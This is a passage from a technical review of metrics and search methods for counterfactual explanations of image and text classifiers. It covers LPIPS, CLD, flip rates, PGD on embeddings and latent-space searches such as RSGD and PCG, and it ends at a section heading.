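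LPIPS is low when an edit keeps shapes and textures roughly where they were. But LPIPS is a neural network, so adversarial noise can affect it too. An edit that people can't see may raise the score if it disturbs the features that LPIPS uses. A search that includes LPIPS in its loss may also find visible changes that hardly affect the score.

Robust LPIPS makes both failures less likely by taking its features from an adversarially trained network. This does not necessarily make the measure less accurate on ordinary images, since adversarial fine-tuning brought CLIP and DINO closer to human judgements of similarity.

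Neither version separates the intended change from drift. Turning a "2" into a "7" has to raise the distance, possibly by more than turning a "1" into a "7" does. LPIPS scores are therefore easiest to interpret when the methods being compared edit the same images towards the same classes.

### IM1 and IM2

Realism scores measure whether an edited image resembles real data. IM1 and IM2, which Van Looveren and Klaise introduced, use autoencoders that have each seen only one class. An autoencoder trained only on 7s reconstructs new 7s well and 2s badly. For an edit from one class to another, the scores are

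IM1 = (target-class autoencoder's error) / (original-class autoencoder's error)

IM2 = (squared difference between the target-class and all-class autoencoders' reconstructions) / (sum of the image's pixel values)

Lower is better for both. (In Sanchez and Tsaftaris's appendix, the formulas and the wording disagree about which autoencoder goes where, so anyone reproducing these scores should state the version used.)

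Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a "2" as a "7" without visibly changing the image. The autoencoder for 2s might reconstruct the edited digit with an error of 2 and the one for 7s with an error of 10, which gives an IM1 of 10/2 = 5. A convincing 7 would score below 1. A high IM1 can therefore show that a prediction flipped without a visible change in the digit.

But neither score uses the original image, so a method could discard the "2", return an unrelated "7" from the training data and do well on both. IM2 also divides by the sum of the pixel values, so extra white ink can lower the score without making the digit more realistic.

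### FID and split FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole set of edited images with a set of real ones. It passes every image through a network called Inception v3 and summarises each set by the mean m and the covariance C of its features:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

With only one feature, this would be the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

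FID does not compare an edited image with its own original. A method that shuffled the photographs, replacing each person with someone else from the same set, would get a perfect score of 0. In Melistas and colleagues' tests on faces with four linked attributes (age, gender, beard and baldness), the GAN had the best FID (27.9, compared with 35.7 for the hierarchical VAE) but did not preserve people's identities or the backgrounds.

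FID also favours edits that change almost nothing, because the edited set then shares nearly all its content with the originals. Split FID (sFID) addresses this by dividing the images into two parts and comparing edited versions of one part with the originals of the other. According to *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023), this removes the bias. Split FID still does not measure whether each edited image preserves the content of its own original.

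### COUT

COUT, short for "counterfactual transition", measures how quickly the prediction changes as the edit is applied piece by piece. It starts from the original image and copies in the edited pixels, beginning with those that changed most. After each step it records the classifier's probabilities for the original class and the target class. The score is the average target probability minus the average original probability, so it lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

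Suppose there are only two classes and the edit is applied in four equal steps. If the probability of the target class starts at 0 and is 0.8, 1, 1 and 1 after each step, its average is 0.825 (taking the midpoint of each step). The other class's average is 0.175, so COUT is 0.825 − 0.175 = 0.65. If the target probability rises evenly from 0 to 1, COUT is 0.

COUT is higher for edits that flip the prediction by strongly changing a few pixels. But it depends entirely on the classifier under test, so an adversarial edit concentrated in a few meaningless pixels can score close to 1.

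### Counterfactual latent divergence

None of these measures shows how far an edit should move an image. Sanchez and Tsaftaris proposed counterfactual latent divergence (CLD), which judges that distance against real examples. The edited image should be further from the original than other members of the original class are, but closer than most members of the target class.

CLD measures distance in the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on the same data. An ordinary autoencoder encodes an image as a single point, whereas a variational one encodes it as a distribution, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023). For each latent dimension, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Sanchez and Tsaftaris compare two images by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their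 distributions, which in one dimension is

KL = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²) / (2σ₂²) − ½

The total is the sum over all dimensions, and their MNIST encoder had 20. When the two standard deviations are equal, the formula reduces to half the squared distance between the means, measured in standard deviations. Swapping the two images can change the result, so the order must stay fixed. Sanchez and Tsaftaris always put the original second.

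The calculation for one edit has four steps:

1. Compute the divergence d between the edited image and the original.
2. Compute the divergence between the original and every real example of the two classes.
3. Let p be the share of target-class examples whose divergence is at most d, and q the share of original-class examples whose divergence is at least d.
4. Compute CLD = log(exp p + exp q), using the natural logarithm.

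Lower values of p and q are better. A high p means the edit moved the image further from the original than most real members of the target class are. A high q means the edited image is still closer to the original than most other members of the original class are.

### Why one CLD score is ambiguous

In an invented example, ten images of the original class have divergences of 2, 3, 4, ..., 11 from the original, and ten images of the target class have divergences of 8, 9, 10, ..., 17. The table shows the CLD of edits of different sizes.

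| Divergence of the edit | p | q | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.10 |
| 9.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 14.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.31 |

The edit that barely moved and the edit that went much too far both score 1.31. A high CLD therefore does not show which failure occurred, and the two need opposite remedies. Studies should report p and q separately, which takes no extra computation.

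The lowest possible CLD is log 2, or 0.69, when p and q are both 0. That requires an edit that lies beyond every original-class example but closer than every target-class example. In the invented data the classes overlap, so no edit can score below 0.89. The lowest achievable score depends on the original image and the pair of classes, so CLD is unsuitable for comparing results across datasets.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris chose this formula over a simple sum because it penalises a high value of either proportion, but the penalty is small. CLD is 0.91 when p is 0 and q is 0.4, compared with 0.89 when both are 0.2. CLD is roughly 0.69 plus the average of p and q, and any difference between them adds at most 0.12.

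CLD also does not account for direction, so an edit could turn a "4" into a smudge, or into a digit of some third class, and still score well if it lands at the right distance. The formula does not require the prediction to flip either. If the autoencoder is insensitive to an adversarial edit, d will be near 0 and CLD near 1.31, which correctly indicates that the edit changed almost nothing. But if the autoencoder is sensitive to the noise, the same edit might land at the ideal distance. Checking the edit's distance to real target-class examples can help catch such cases.

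### CLD on handwritten digits

Sanchez and Tsaftaris tested CLD on edits that turn MNIST digits into other digits. Their own method uses a diffusion model to convert the original digit into noise, then remove the noise step by step while a classifier's gradient steers the image towards the new class. They compared it with the method by Van Looveren and Klaise and with one by Schut and colleagues. The latter repeatedly adjusts the image using a classifier's gradients, much as an adversarial attack does.

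| Method | IM1 | IM2 | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and Tsaftaris | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.08 |
| Schut and colleagues | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.19 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

The diffusion method does best on all three measures, but second place depends on the measure. Schut and colleagues' method comes second on IM1 and CLD, while Van Looveren and Klaise's comes second on IM2, where it beats Schut and colleagues' by a factor of two.

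Returning the original digit unchanged would give a CLD of 1.31, so an average of 1.25 is only a little better than no edit. Even 1.08 is ambiguous, because an edit gets that score if p and q are both 0.39, or if one is 0 and the other is 0.67. The published averages do not show which is typical.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris also varied the guidance strength, which sets how strongly the classifier's gradient changes the image, from 0 to 3. CLD was lowest at 0.7. At 0, the method reconstructs the original, and CLD is high because the image has barely changed. At 3, the classifier's gradient dominates and the image loses the features of the original digit, so CLD is high again.

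This U-shaped curve is good evidence that CLD responds to both kinds of failure, and here the guidance strength shows which one occurred. The comparison with the other two methods is less convincing because Sanchez and Tsaftaris used the setting that minimised CLD and then compared methods on CLD, which favours their own method. Its lead on IM1 and IM2 does not come directly from that choice.

### CLD in later benchmarks

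Melistas and colleagues use CLD in their 2024 benchmark to measure whether an edit changes more than it should. They multiply exp p and exp q by weights that depend on how strongly the edited attribute affects the image. Their scores run from 0.27 to 0.38, below the original formula's minimum of 0.69, so they aren't comparable with the 2022 scores.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026), which adds a small trainable module to a frozen text-to-image model, uses the same benchmark. The table shows its results on faces alongside those of the three older generators. F1 is a score out of 100 for how often a separate classifier recognises the requested change.

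| Generator | CLD | FID | F1, changing age | F1, changing beard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.299 | 59.4 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.305 | 35.7 | 65.4 | 44.1 |
| GAN | 0.304 | 27.9 | 41.3 | 23.3 |
| Causal-Adapter | 0.310 | 8.2 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| Causal-Adapter, localised edits | 0.301 | 5.2 | 57.1 | 48.2 |

The VAE has the best CLD, although its images are the least realistic and it often fails to make the requested change. The basic form of Causal-Adapter has the worst CLD, despite a much better FID and the highest score for changing beards. Separate values of p and q might explain this, but the published results include only the combined score.

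Confining Causal-Adapter's edits to the relevant part of the face improves its CLD from 0.310 to 0.301, but makes edits to every attribute fail more often. The largest drop in success is for baldness, from 58.8 to 51.4.

The differences are also very small. On brain scans, localised edits scored 0.332, compared with 0.347 for the best older generator, which *Causal-Adapter* reports as a 4% reduction. The drop of 0.015 corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points in a weighted average of p and q. The 4% figure means little, because the lowest possible score is generally not 0 and depends on the weights.

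CLD reduces all changes to one distance, so it cannot directly show whether the attributes that should stay the same did, although *Causal-Adapter* describes it as a test of this. An edit that adds a beard and one that changes the person's age could have the same d. Classifiers for the individual attributes, which the benchmark includes, are better suited to this test.

### Measuring change in text

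For text, the usual counterpart to a latent distance is embedding similarity, the cosine similarity between an encoder's representations of the original and edited versions. It tends to be high when an edit stays on topic and keeps most of the wording. It can also be high when a small change reverses the meaning, since sentence encoders often place "the film was good" close to "the film was not good".

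Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, usually in words or characters. Many studies divide it by the length of the text. Changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" replaces one word of four, for a distance of 0.25. Changing the original to "I enjoyed this movie" replaces all four words, for a distance of 1, but hardly alters the meaning. Edit distance therefore scores an edit as small if it changes few words, regardless of how much it changes the meaning.

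Both measures can also favour clumsy edits. To detect these, researchers often compute perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the words of a text. But perplexity doesn't take the original text into account, so a fluent text about something else can score well.

### Flip rate against change

A method can usually raise its flip rate by making larger edits. When Farid and colleagues compared image methods, those that flipped more predictions generally produced edits that were less similar to the originals. The flip rate had a rank correlation of −0.83 with a cosine similarity between the original and edited images, a measure that other researchers had introduced.

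A single pair of numbers for each method is therefore hard to interpret. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) compares a method called C-VCE with L-DVCE, an older diffusion method. C-VCE predicts named attributes such as "smiling" inside the diffusion model. The user switches one attribute on or off, and a mask limits the edit to the parts of the image relevant to that attribute. The table shows the results on photographs of faces.

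| | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 99.84% | 97.88% |
| Pixel distance (L1) | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |
| Split FID | 11.65 | 11.42 |
| Same person still recognisable | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Face detector finds no face | 3.84% | 2.44% |

C-VCE changes the pixels 31% less, but its flip rate is two percentage points lower. These figures alone do not show whether C-VCE is the better method or just uses a setting that makes smaller changes.

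Oueslati and colleagues ran each method at five strengths and plotted the flip rate against the amount of change. At any given flip rate, C-VCE had a lower L1 distance, so its advantage does not come only from making weaker edits. L-DVCE flips 99.84% of predictions with a split FID of 11.65, but raising the flip rate to 100% pushes the split FID above 24. The strongest settings also produce unnatural white patches in the images.

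In another test, both methods had to add a beard to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in the training data. L-DVCE flipped the prediction for 74.8% of the images, often by adding unconvincing facial hair, while C-VCE flipped it for only 1.3%. Oueslati and colleagues treat C-VCE's low rate as a strength, because the method avoids making implausible images. It is also a limitation for probing a classifier, because C-VCE rarely produces the images needed to test how the classifier responds to a bearded woman.

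C-VCE's average pixel distance in this test was 0.0182, higher than the 0.0156 in the main comparison, yet the requested change did not appear in its images. A moderate pixel distance therefore does not show that an edit succeeded.

### The same trade-off in text

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, study the trade-off for text classifiers. In their method, iFlip, a language model rewrites a text and the classifier labels the new version. If the label has not changed, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that matter most to the prediction, a written critique, or a combination. The process stops at the first flip or after a fixed number of attempts.

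Averaged over all tests, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% relative to three earlier methods and lowered embedding similarity by 4.95%. The results differed greatly between tasks. The table shows the results for film reviews (positive or negative) and news articles (four topics), with Qwen3-32B as the language model and BERT as the classifier.

| Method | Flip rate, reviews | Similarity, reviews | Flip rate, news | Similarity, news |
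|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 68.4% | 0.900 | 16.4% | 0.864 |
| CGG | 86.3% | 0.877 | 36.4% | 0.697 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 84.8% | 0.821 | 43.6% | 0.570 |
| iFlip, written critique | 98.0% | 0.878 | 73.2% | 0.536 |
| iFlip, combined feedback | 97.0% | 0.868 | 97.5% | 0.465 |

For reviews, iFlip flips nearly every prediction with little loss of similarity. For news, similarity falls with every increase in the flip rate, down to 0.465 for the method that flips almost every prediction.

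The low similarity of 0.465 may not be drift, because turning a sports report into a business report means replacing much of its content, whereas a few words can turn a good review into a bad one. A reference like the one in CLD would help interpret the score. If two real articles on the same topic typically had a similarity of 0.3, then 0.465 would be a modest change.

FIZLE's high similarity for news is also less impressive because it left the prediction unchanged for more than four in five articles. A method that barely edits the text will score well on similarity but fail to flip the prediction. Averaging similarity only over successful edits removes this advantage, but it can favor a weak method that succeeds only on texts that need little change. The fairest comparison uses only the inputs whose predictions both methods flipped.

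The stopping point matters for text, as it does for PGD. When Wang and colleagues let iFlip continue after the first flip, the extra rounds usually made the text more fluent but changed more of it. The flip rate also fell because some later rewrites undid a successful flip. Pointing the language model to the most important words, rather than the least important, reduced the number of edits by 11% and raised the flip rate by about 1%.

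Wang and colleagues also asked three people to rate edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.13 for iFlip with written critiques, 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. The study is tiny, but its raters preferred iFlip to FIZLE, even though FIZLE had higher similarity scores on news with all three language models tested. The raters were judging how well an edit showed how to reach a different outcome, and some of the earlier methods' edits had changed only part of a name or left the prediction unchanged.

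## What happens when the search runs in a latent space?

PGD can edit a representation directly instead of editing pixels. The term "latent-space search" refers to two different procedures. One edits an embedding, an encoder's representation of an image or text, and passes the edited vector to the classifier's last layer. The other edits the latent code that a generator turns into an image, and passes that image through the whole classifier.

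An edited embedding may not match any real input. For example, ResNet-50's pooled features are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative. If a search step lowers one of them to −0.1, no image can produce the resulting vector. Decoding an edited latent code always produces an image, which people can inspect or test on other models. But that image may look unnatural, or differ from the original in ways that weren't needed to flip the prediction.

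### PGD on embeddings

Gemou and colleagues tested linear classifiers, or heads, that ran on the embeddings of eight frozen encoders: ResNet-50, ViT and DINOv2 for images, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa for text, and CLIP and SigLIP2 for both. The tasks were to recognise drawn shapes, handwritten digits and pneumonia in chest X-rays, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones (IMDb), and to classify films from their posters and plot summaries (MM-IMDb).

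Each search takes the runner-up class t as its target and repeats one update:

z ← Π(z + η · ∇h_t(z))

Here z is the embedding, h_t is the target's score, η is the step size, and Π moves z back to within an L2 distance τ of the original embedding. The search stops when the prediction changes or the iterations run out.

Unlike a pixel budget, τ directly caps the latent divergence in that encoder. Because the head is linear, the gradient of the target's score is that class's weight vector everywhere. The embedding therefore moves in a straight line until the prediction changes or it reaches the edge of the allowed ball, where it stays.

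For each dataset, the table compares the two encoders with the closest accuracies.

| Dataset | Encoders | Accuracy gap | Flip rate gap | Gap in average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 53 points | 57 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 65 points | 47 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 0.01 | 27 points | 29 |
| IMDb | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 19 points | 44 |
| MM-IMDb | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 15 points | 6 |

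Pairing the encoders by validation loss instead of accuracy gave the same pairs and the same gaps. The ranking of models also stayed broadly the same under other optimisers, step sizes, radii and iteration limits, although step size and radius mattered more than the optimiser. These checks do not solve the earlier problem of comparing radii across encoders.

### The same embeddings with a different head

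Retraining only the head avoids that problem, because the embeddings and their scale stay fixed. Gemou and colleagues trained several heads on each encoder's embeddings, changing only the random initial weights. On MNIST with ViT embeddings, the flip rate varied by 22 percentage points between heads, while accuracy varied by 0.01. On film reviews with BERT embeddings, the flip rate varied by 33 points, while accuracy was the same to two decimal places. The largest range was 59 points, for combined ViT and RoBERTa embeddings of film posters and plots. For chest X-rays with ViT embeddings, the range was only 6 points.

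The position of the decision boundary explains at least part of this. When the researchers varied the penalty on large weights, the average distance to the boundary shifted, but accuracy hardly changed. Heads with a larger average distance had lower flip rates.

The heads differ partly because their training stops early, based on validation accuracy, which could leave traces of their random starting weights. Fitting a linear head with cross-entropy is a convex problem with no separate local minima, so heads trained to convergence would make nearly the same predictions.

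The search itself can add to the variation, because it only raises the target class's score and ignores the original class's score. Suppose an embedding has two values, the original class A has weights (3, 0), the target class B has weights (0, 1), and A leads by 3. The boundary is about 0.95 units away (3/√10). But the search moves along (0, 1), which narrows the gap by only 1 per unit, so it needs 3 units to reach the boundary and fails if the radius is 2.

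Subtracting 3 from the first weight of both classes changes both scores by the same amount for any given input, so no prediction changes. But B's weights become (−3, 1), and the search now reaches the boundary after 0.95 units. Two heads that agree on every input can therefore have different flip rates in this test. It is unknown how much of the measured variation comes from this. A search that lowered the margin would avoid the problem. A linear head doesn't need a search, since the exact distance to the boundary can be calculated from the weights.

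### Where the flips end up

A flip is more informative if the edited embedding lies near real examples of the new class. Gemou and colleagues measure this data support by the distance from an embedding to the 20th-nearest example of the target class; a smaller distance means stronger support. They sort searches into three outcomes: supported flips, unsupported flips that end in a sparse region, and searches that do not change the prediction.

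Across datasets, the rate of supported flips, those that ended near real target-class examples, closely tracked the overall flip rate. More searches failed on chest X-rays and fewer flips were supported, perhaps because the differences between healthy and diseased lungs are subtle.

This is evidence against assuming that PGD always drifts into empty regions, but it comes from a search that can hardly drift. The distance to the 20th-nearest target example can change by at most the distance the embedding moves. If it starts at 10 units and the embedding moves 1 unit, it ends between 9 and 11. With a small radius, the starting point therefore largely determines the support. The search also stops at the first flip, so there is little overshoot. The result also depends on the cutoff for a "supported" flip, and the paper gives no number for it.

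The finding therefore does not carry over to PGD on pixels, where a small budget still allows large changes in the features. But it suggests that limiting movement in the representation and stopping at the first flip can keep a search near real data, at least with a linear head.

Data support also helps predict which searches succeed. Gemou and colleagues fitted models that predicted flips on held-out examples. Distance to the boundary was much more informative than accuracy or loss, and adding data support improved the predictions further. With a linear head, boundary distance should matter almost by definition, so the gain from data support is more interesting. Using the 5th, 10th or 50th neighbour instead of the 20th made little difference.

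A modified search penalised both the distance moved and the distance to nearby target examples, to keep the result close to real data. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed to reach the class "3" and ended 11.32 units from its nearest real 3s. The modified search flipped the prediction and ended 6.06 units away. It also rescaled the step size and the radius to fit the data, so the penalties may not account for all of the improvement.

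To show what such an endpoint might look like, the researchers retrieve the nearest training image of the target class. This image is only a neighbour of the edited embedding, and producing an edited version of the original would require a generator.

### Searching a generator's code

A generator g turns a short code z into an image g(z). An encoder finds a code that reproduces the photograph to be edited. The search then adjusts that code using the gradient of the classifier's loss, backpropagated through the generator. This approach is appealing because a generator trained on faces mostly produces faces and cannot easily produce the pixel noise that ordinary PGD relies on.

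An early method of this kind, REVISE, comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They designed it for people whom a model expects to default on credit. REVISE minimises

loss(f(g(z)), desired class) + λ · distance(x, g(z))

where f is the classifier, x is the original record and λ sets how much closeness counts. It takes gradient steps on z until the prediction changes.

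A generator makes realistic outputs more likely but doesn't guarantee them. For one client, an older method recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, while REVISE spread smaller changes over seven features. But with a neural network as the classifier, REVISE recommended a latest bill of 2,060 and a maximum bill over six months of 1,549. This is impossible, because the maximum must be at least as large as the latest bill.

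Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, drop the distance term. Their method repeats z ← z + η · ∇f(g(z)) until the classifier's score reaches a chosen value. For faces, they raise scores below 0.5 to 0.75 and lower the others to 0.25. The search has no projection, so only the stopping rule limits how far the latent code z moves.

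On MNIST, the method turned a 4 into a 9 by extending and curling its left prong, a change that is easy to see and understand. For faces, Goldwasser and Hooker also trained linear models to predict attributes such as makeup and facial hair from the latent code, and described each edit by how much it changed each attribute's score. One edit that used the gender classifier's gradient shortened a person's hair, but the scores didn't reflect this because hair length was not among the attributes. The attribute models are also not an independent check, because they use the same code that the search edits.

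Another weakness is that the generator reconstructed some photographs with a different profile, eyes or hair before any search had begun. Comparing the final image with the unedited reconstruction, instead of the original photograph, avoids counting these errors as part of the edit.

Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for a method that is easy to implement and did not benchmark it against many others, so their examples show that it can work but not how often.

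### Realistic images that fool the classifier

Real images occupy a tiny part of pixel space because neighbouring pixels depend on one another. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface and call it the data manifold. Searching in a latent space is meant to keep the edited images on this surface.

Ordinary PGD moves images off the data manifold by almost the shortest route. In a 2018 experiment, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* took letters edited by PGD and looked for the closest image that the known process for drawing them could produce. That image was almost always the unedited letter, so the edits were nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

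The paper ran PGD on the code instead. Each value of the code could change by at most 0.3, and the search maximised the classifier's loss on the decoded image. This also produced wrong predictions, but such images were much harder to find. The edits were recognisable, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

These on-manifold adversarial examples look like ordinary mistakes on unusual but realistic images. With more training data, the classifier's error rate on new images and the success rate of the on-manifold search both fell, but the success rate of pixel PGD barely changed. The on-manifold flip rate, unlike the pixel flip rate, therefore measures something close to ordinary generalisation.

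A flip found by searching a latent space may be a model error or a real change of class, depending on the generator. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* used a separate generator for each class, so an edited 8 should still be an 8 and a flip counts as an error. A generator trained on all the digits might turn the same 8 into a real 9, and the new prediction would then be correct. Because the search and the flip can look identical in both cases, a person or a model not used in the search has to classify the edited image. The quality of the generator also matters. On photographs of faces, most of the on-manifold images were not very realistic.

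### Searching over named attributes

Another way to control a latent search is to let it change only attributes that a user has named. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses CLIP to find a direction in an image generator's code for each phrase, such as "bangs" or "pale skin". The search adjusts only how far to move along each direction, within fixed limits. Its loss also penalizes changes to the picture's structure and to the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect, so a flipped prediction should be a mistake.

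To check this, the researchers asked 34 people whether the edited images still belonged to their original category. Participants agreed in 91–94% of cases for faces and 88–90% for animals.

Luo and colleagues compared two ways of updating the attribute strengths. One is plain gradient descent, and the other is a version they call PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. SSIM measures structural similarity between images, and identical images score 1.

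| Classifier | Flip rate, plain | Flip rate, PGD | SSIM, plain | SSIM, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 67.2% | 50.2% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Gender | 49.4% | 42.8% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Moustache | 36.3% | 25.1% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

PGD flipped fewer predictions than the standard plain update but kept the images more similar to the originals. The difference comes from PGD's signed steps, not from projection, because the plain update also returns the attribute strengths to the allowed range. Luo and colleagues observed that PGD often jumped back and forth around a solution without reaching it. They suggest that fixed-size steps make the search less precise by confining it to a grid of possible strengths.

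The results cover only one setting for each method, so they do not show which is better. Plain descent might have matched PGD's similarity if it had stopped earlier.

The flip rate also depends on which attributes the search can change. With five attributes, such as bangs, blond hair and pale skin, the search flipped 62% of the age classifier's predictions. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so reports of flip rates from this kind of search should list the attributes it could change.

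### Measuring steps by their effect on the image

Plain gradient descent on a latent code measures distance the same way in every direction, but equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts. Some steps also lead to codes unlike any used to train the generator, where its output is unreliable. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (Pegios, Feragen and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by changing how the search measures distance.

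Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each code value. A small step dz changes the output by J·dz, and the squared length of that change is dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz. The matrix JᵀJ therefore measures steps in the code by their effect on the output, and mathematicians call it a pullback metric. Pegios and colleagues add a term for the generator's uncertainty, which grows away from the training data and makes steps into empty regions expensive. With M for the combined matrix, the update is

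z ← z − η · r / ‖r‖, where r = M⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss)

For example, suppose one unit of the first code value changes the output by 10 units, and one unit of the second changes it by 1. If the gradient is (5, 1), a plain step mostly moves the first value. If we ignore the uncertainty term, M has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so r is (0.05, 1) and the step mostly moves the second value. The second value lowers the loss by 1 for each unit of output change, compared with 0.5 for the first, so moving it reaches the flip with less change to the output.

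The researchers call this method RSGD. A variant, RSGD-C, measures the change in the features just before the classifier's final layer instead of in its output. They tested both on census records, where the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Search | Steps | Flip rate | Average score for the new class | Average change (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent | 50 | 99% | 0.93 | 2.97 |
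| RSGD | 50 | 70% | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| RSGD-C | 50 | 67% | 0.63 | 1.03 |
| Plain descent | 150 | 99% | 0.94 | 3.65 |
| RSGD | 150 | 97% | 0.89 | 1.80 |
| RSGD-C | 150 | 97% | 0.89 | 1.83 |

After 50 steps, plain descent changes the records more than RSGD does, but it also flips more predictions and goes deeper into the new class. A fairer comparison is between plain descent after 50 steps and RSGD after 150, when their flip rates and scores are similar. RSGD then changes the records 39% less. Including the classifier's features in the metric gives no further benefit here.

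### A path through robust features

Zaher and colleagues argue that these methods fail on high-resolution images for three reasons. Plain gradient descent doesn't account for how the generator curves the latent space, so it can leave the data manifold. Descent from a single point uses only local information, so it may settle in an on-manifold region that fools the classifier. A powerful generator can also produce details that exploit a weak distance measure. RSGD's pixel distance poorly matches what people see, and RSGD-C relies on features from an ordinary classifier, which respond to adversarial noise.

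An alternative method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures change in the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is separate from the classifier under test. PCG searches for a path of images instead of one edited image. The path starts at the original image and initially ends at a real image of the target class. The search minimises the path's energy, which is the sum of the squared feature changes between neighbouring images. Squaring penalises sudden jumps, because ten changes of size 1 add 10 to the energy, while a single change of size 10 adds 100.

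The search has two phases:

1. Keep both ends fixed and adjust the images in between for 200 steps to lower the energy.
2. Release the far end and add the classifier's loss, with a weight that starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps, for 300 steps in total. At regular intervals, find the image on the path that is closest to the original and already has the target class, make it the new end of the path, and fill in new images between the old ones.

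Most searches start from the original image and change it until the prediction flips. PCG starts from an image that already has the target class and moves it towards the original, so it fails when the final image crosses back over the decision boundary.

The table shows results on AFHQ, a dataset of cats, dogs and wild animals. LPIPS and robust LPIPS are the perceptual distances described earlier. The semantic margin measures data support in the features of an adversarially trained Inception-V3. It is the edited image's average distance to the 16 nearest images of other classes minus its average distance to the 16 nearest of the target class, so a positive value means the image lies closer to the target class.

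| Method | Flip rate | Pixel distance (L2) | LPIPS | Robust LPIPS | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.67 | −0.48 |
| Plain latent descent | 92% | 1.49 | 0.93 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 1.32 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 1.45 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

REVISE has the highest flip rate and the smallest pixel distance, but the worst semantic margin, meaning its images typically lie closer to other classes than to the class the classifier now predicts. PCG flips slightly fewer predictions, but its robust LPIPS is about a quarter of REVISE's.

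PCG has a built-in advantage on robust LPIPS and the semantic margin, because it minimises change in adversarially trained features and both measures use such features. Zaher and colleagues used a different network for scoring, but adversarially trained networks tend to respond to similar things. Measured with the robust Inception-V3, the distance between the original and edited images was 0.31 for PCG and 1.75 for RSGD-C. With an ordinary VGG-16, which resembles the optimised measure less, the distances were 0.53 and 0.65, so PCG's lead shrank from more than fivefold to about 18%. PCG's large lead on standard LPIPS is better evidence that the improvement is not confined to robust features.

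The comparison also put the older methods at a disadvantage. They all ran for 500 steps, the same number as PCG. Plain descent has no distance penalty, so it can keep drifting if it continues after the flip. Goldwasser and Hooker stop a nearly identical search once it reaches the target score, and PCG repeatedly returns to the nearest flip on its path. The version of RSGD tested here also lacks the uncertainty term that keeps the original RSGD near its training data, because the image generator provides no uncertainty estimate.

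The semantic margin of 0.74 may be less stable than it looks. In a separate test of PCG's components on the same dataset, the default version scored 0.42, still far above RSGD-C's 0.05.

PCG's results at different classifier weights show the trade-off between flipping predictions and staying close to the original images. With the weight fixed at 0.0001, the images stayed very close to the originals, with a robust LPIPS distance of 0.03, but only 37% kept the target class. Fixing the weight at 4 raised that share to 87% but also raised the distance to 0.41. The rising weight did better on both measures than any fixed weight of 0.01 or more, with 95% of images keeping the target class at a distance of 0.13.

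The choice of starting target image mattered little. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG 15 times for each input, with different target images. When PCG turned cats into dogs, the 15 results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs do, measured by LPIPS. Random restarts of PGD on pixels, by contrast, reach a similar loss through almost unrelated edits.

Adversarially training the classifier achieves much of the improvement without a path search. In another comparison on AFHQ, plain latent descent had a robust LPIPS of 0.71 against an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.32 against an adversarially trained one, while PCG scored 0.19 against the ordinary network. Changing the classifier thus closed three quarters of the gap between plain latent descent and PCG. But the resulting edits explain the adversarially trained classifier, so they can't replace PCG for studying the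 ordinary one.

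## When does a flip show what the model relies on?

Any flip shows that the model is sensitive to the edit that caused it. A model relies on a feature, such as hair colour, if changing that feature, and little else, changes its predictions on many inputs, which is a stronger claim. People who use flips as explanations want to make the stronger claim, so they have argued about how counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial perturbations and built tests to tell them apart.

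### The same search, with different results

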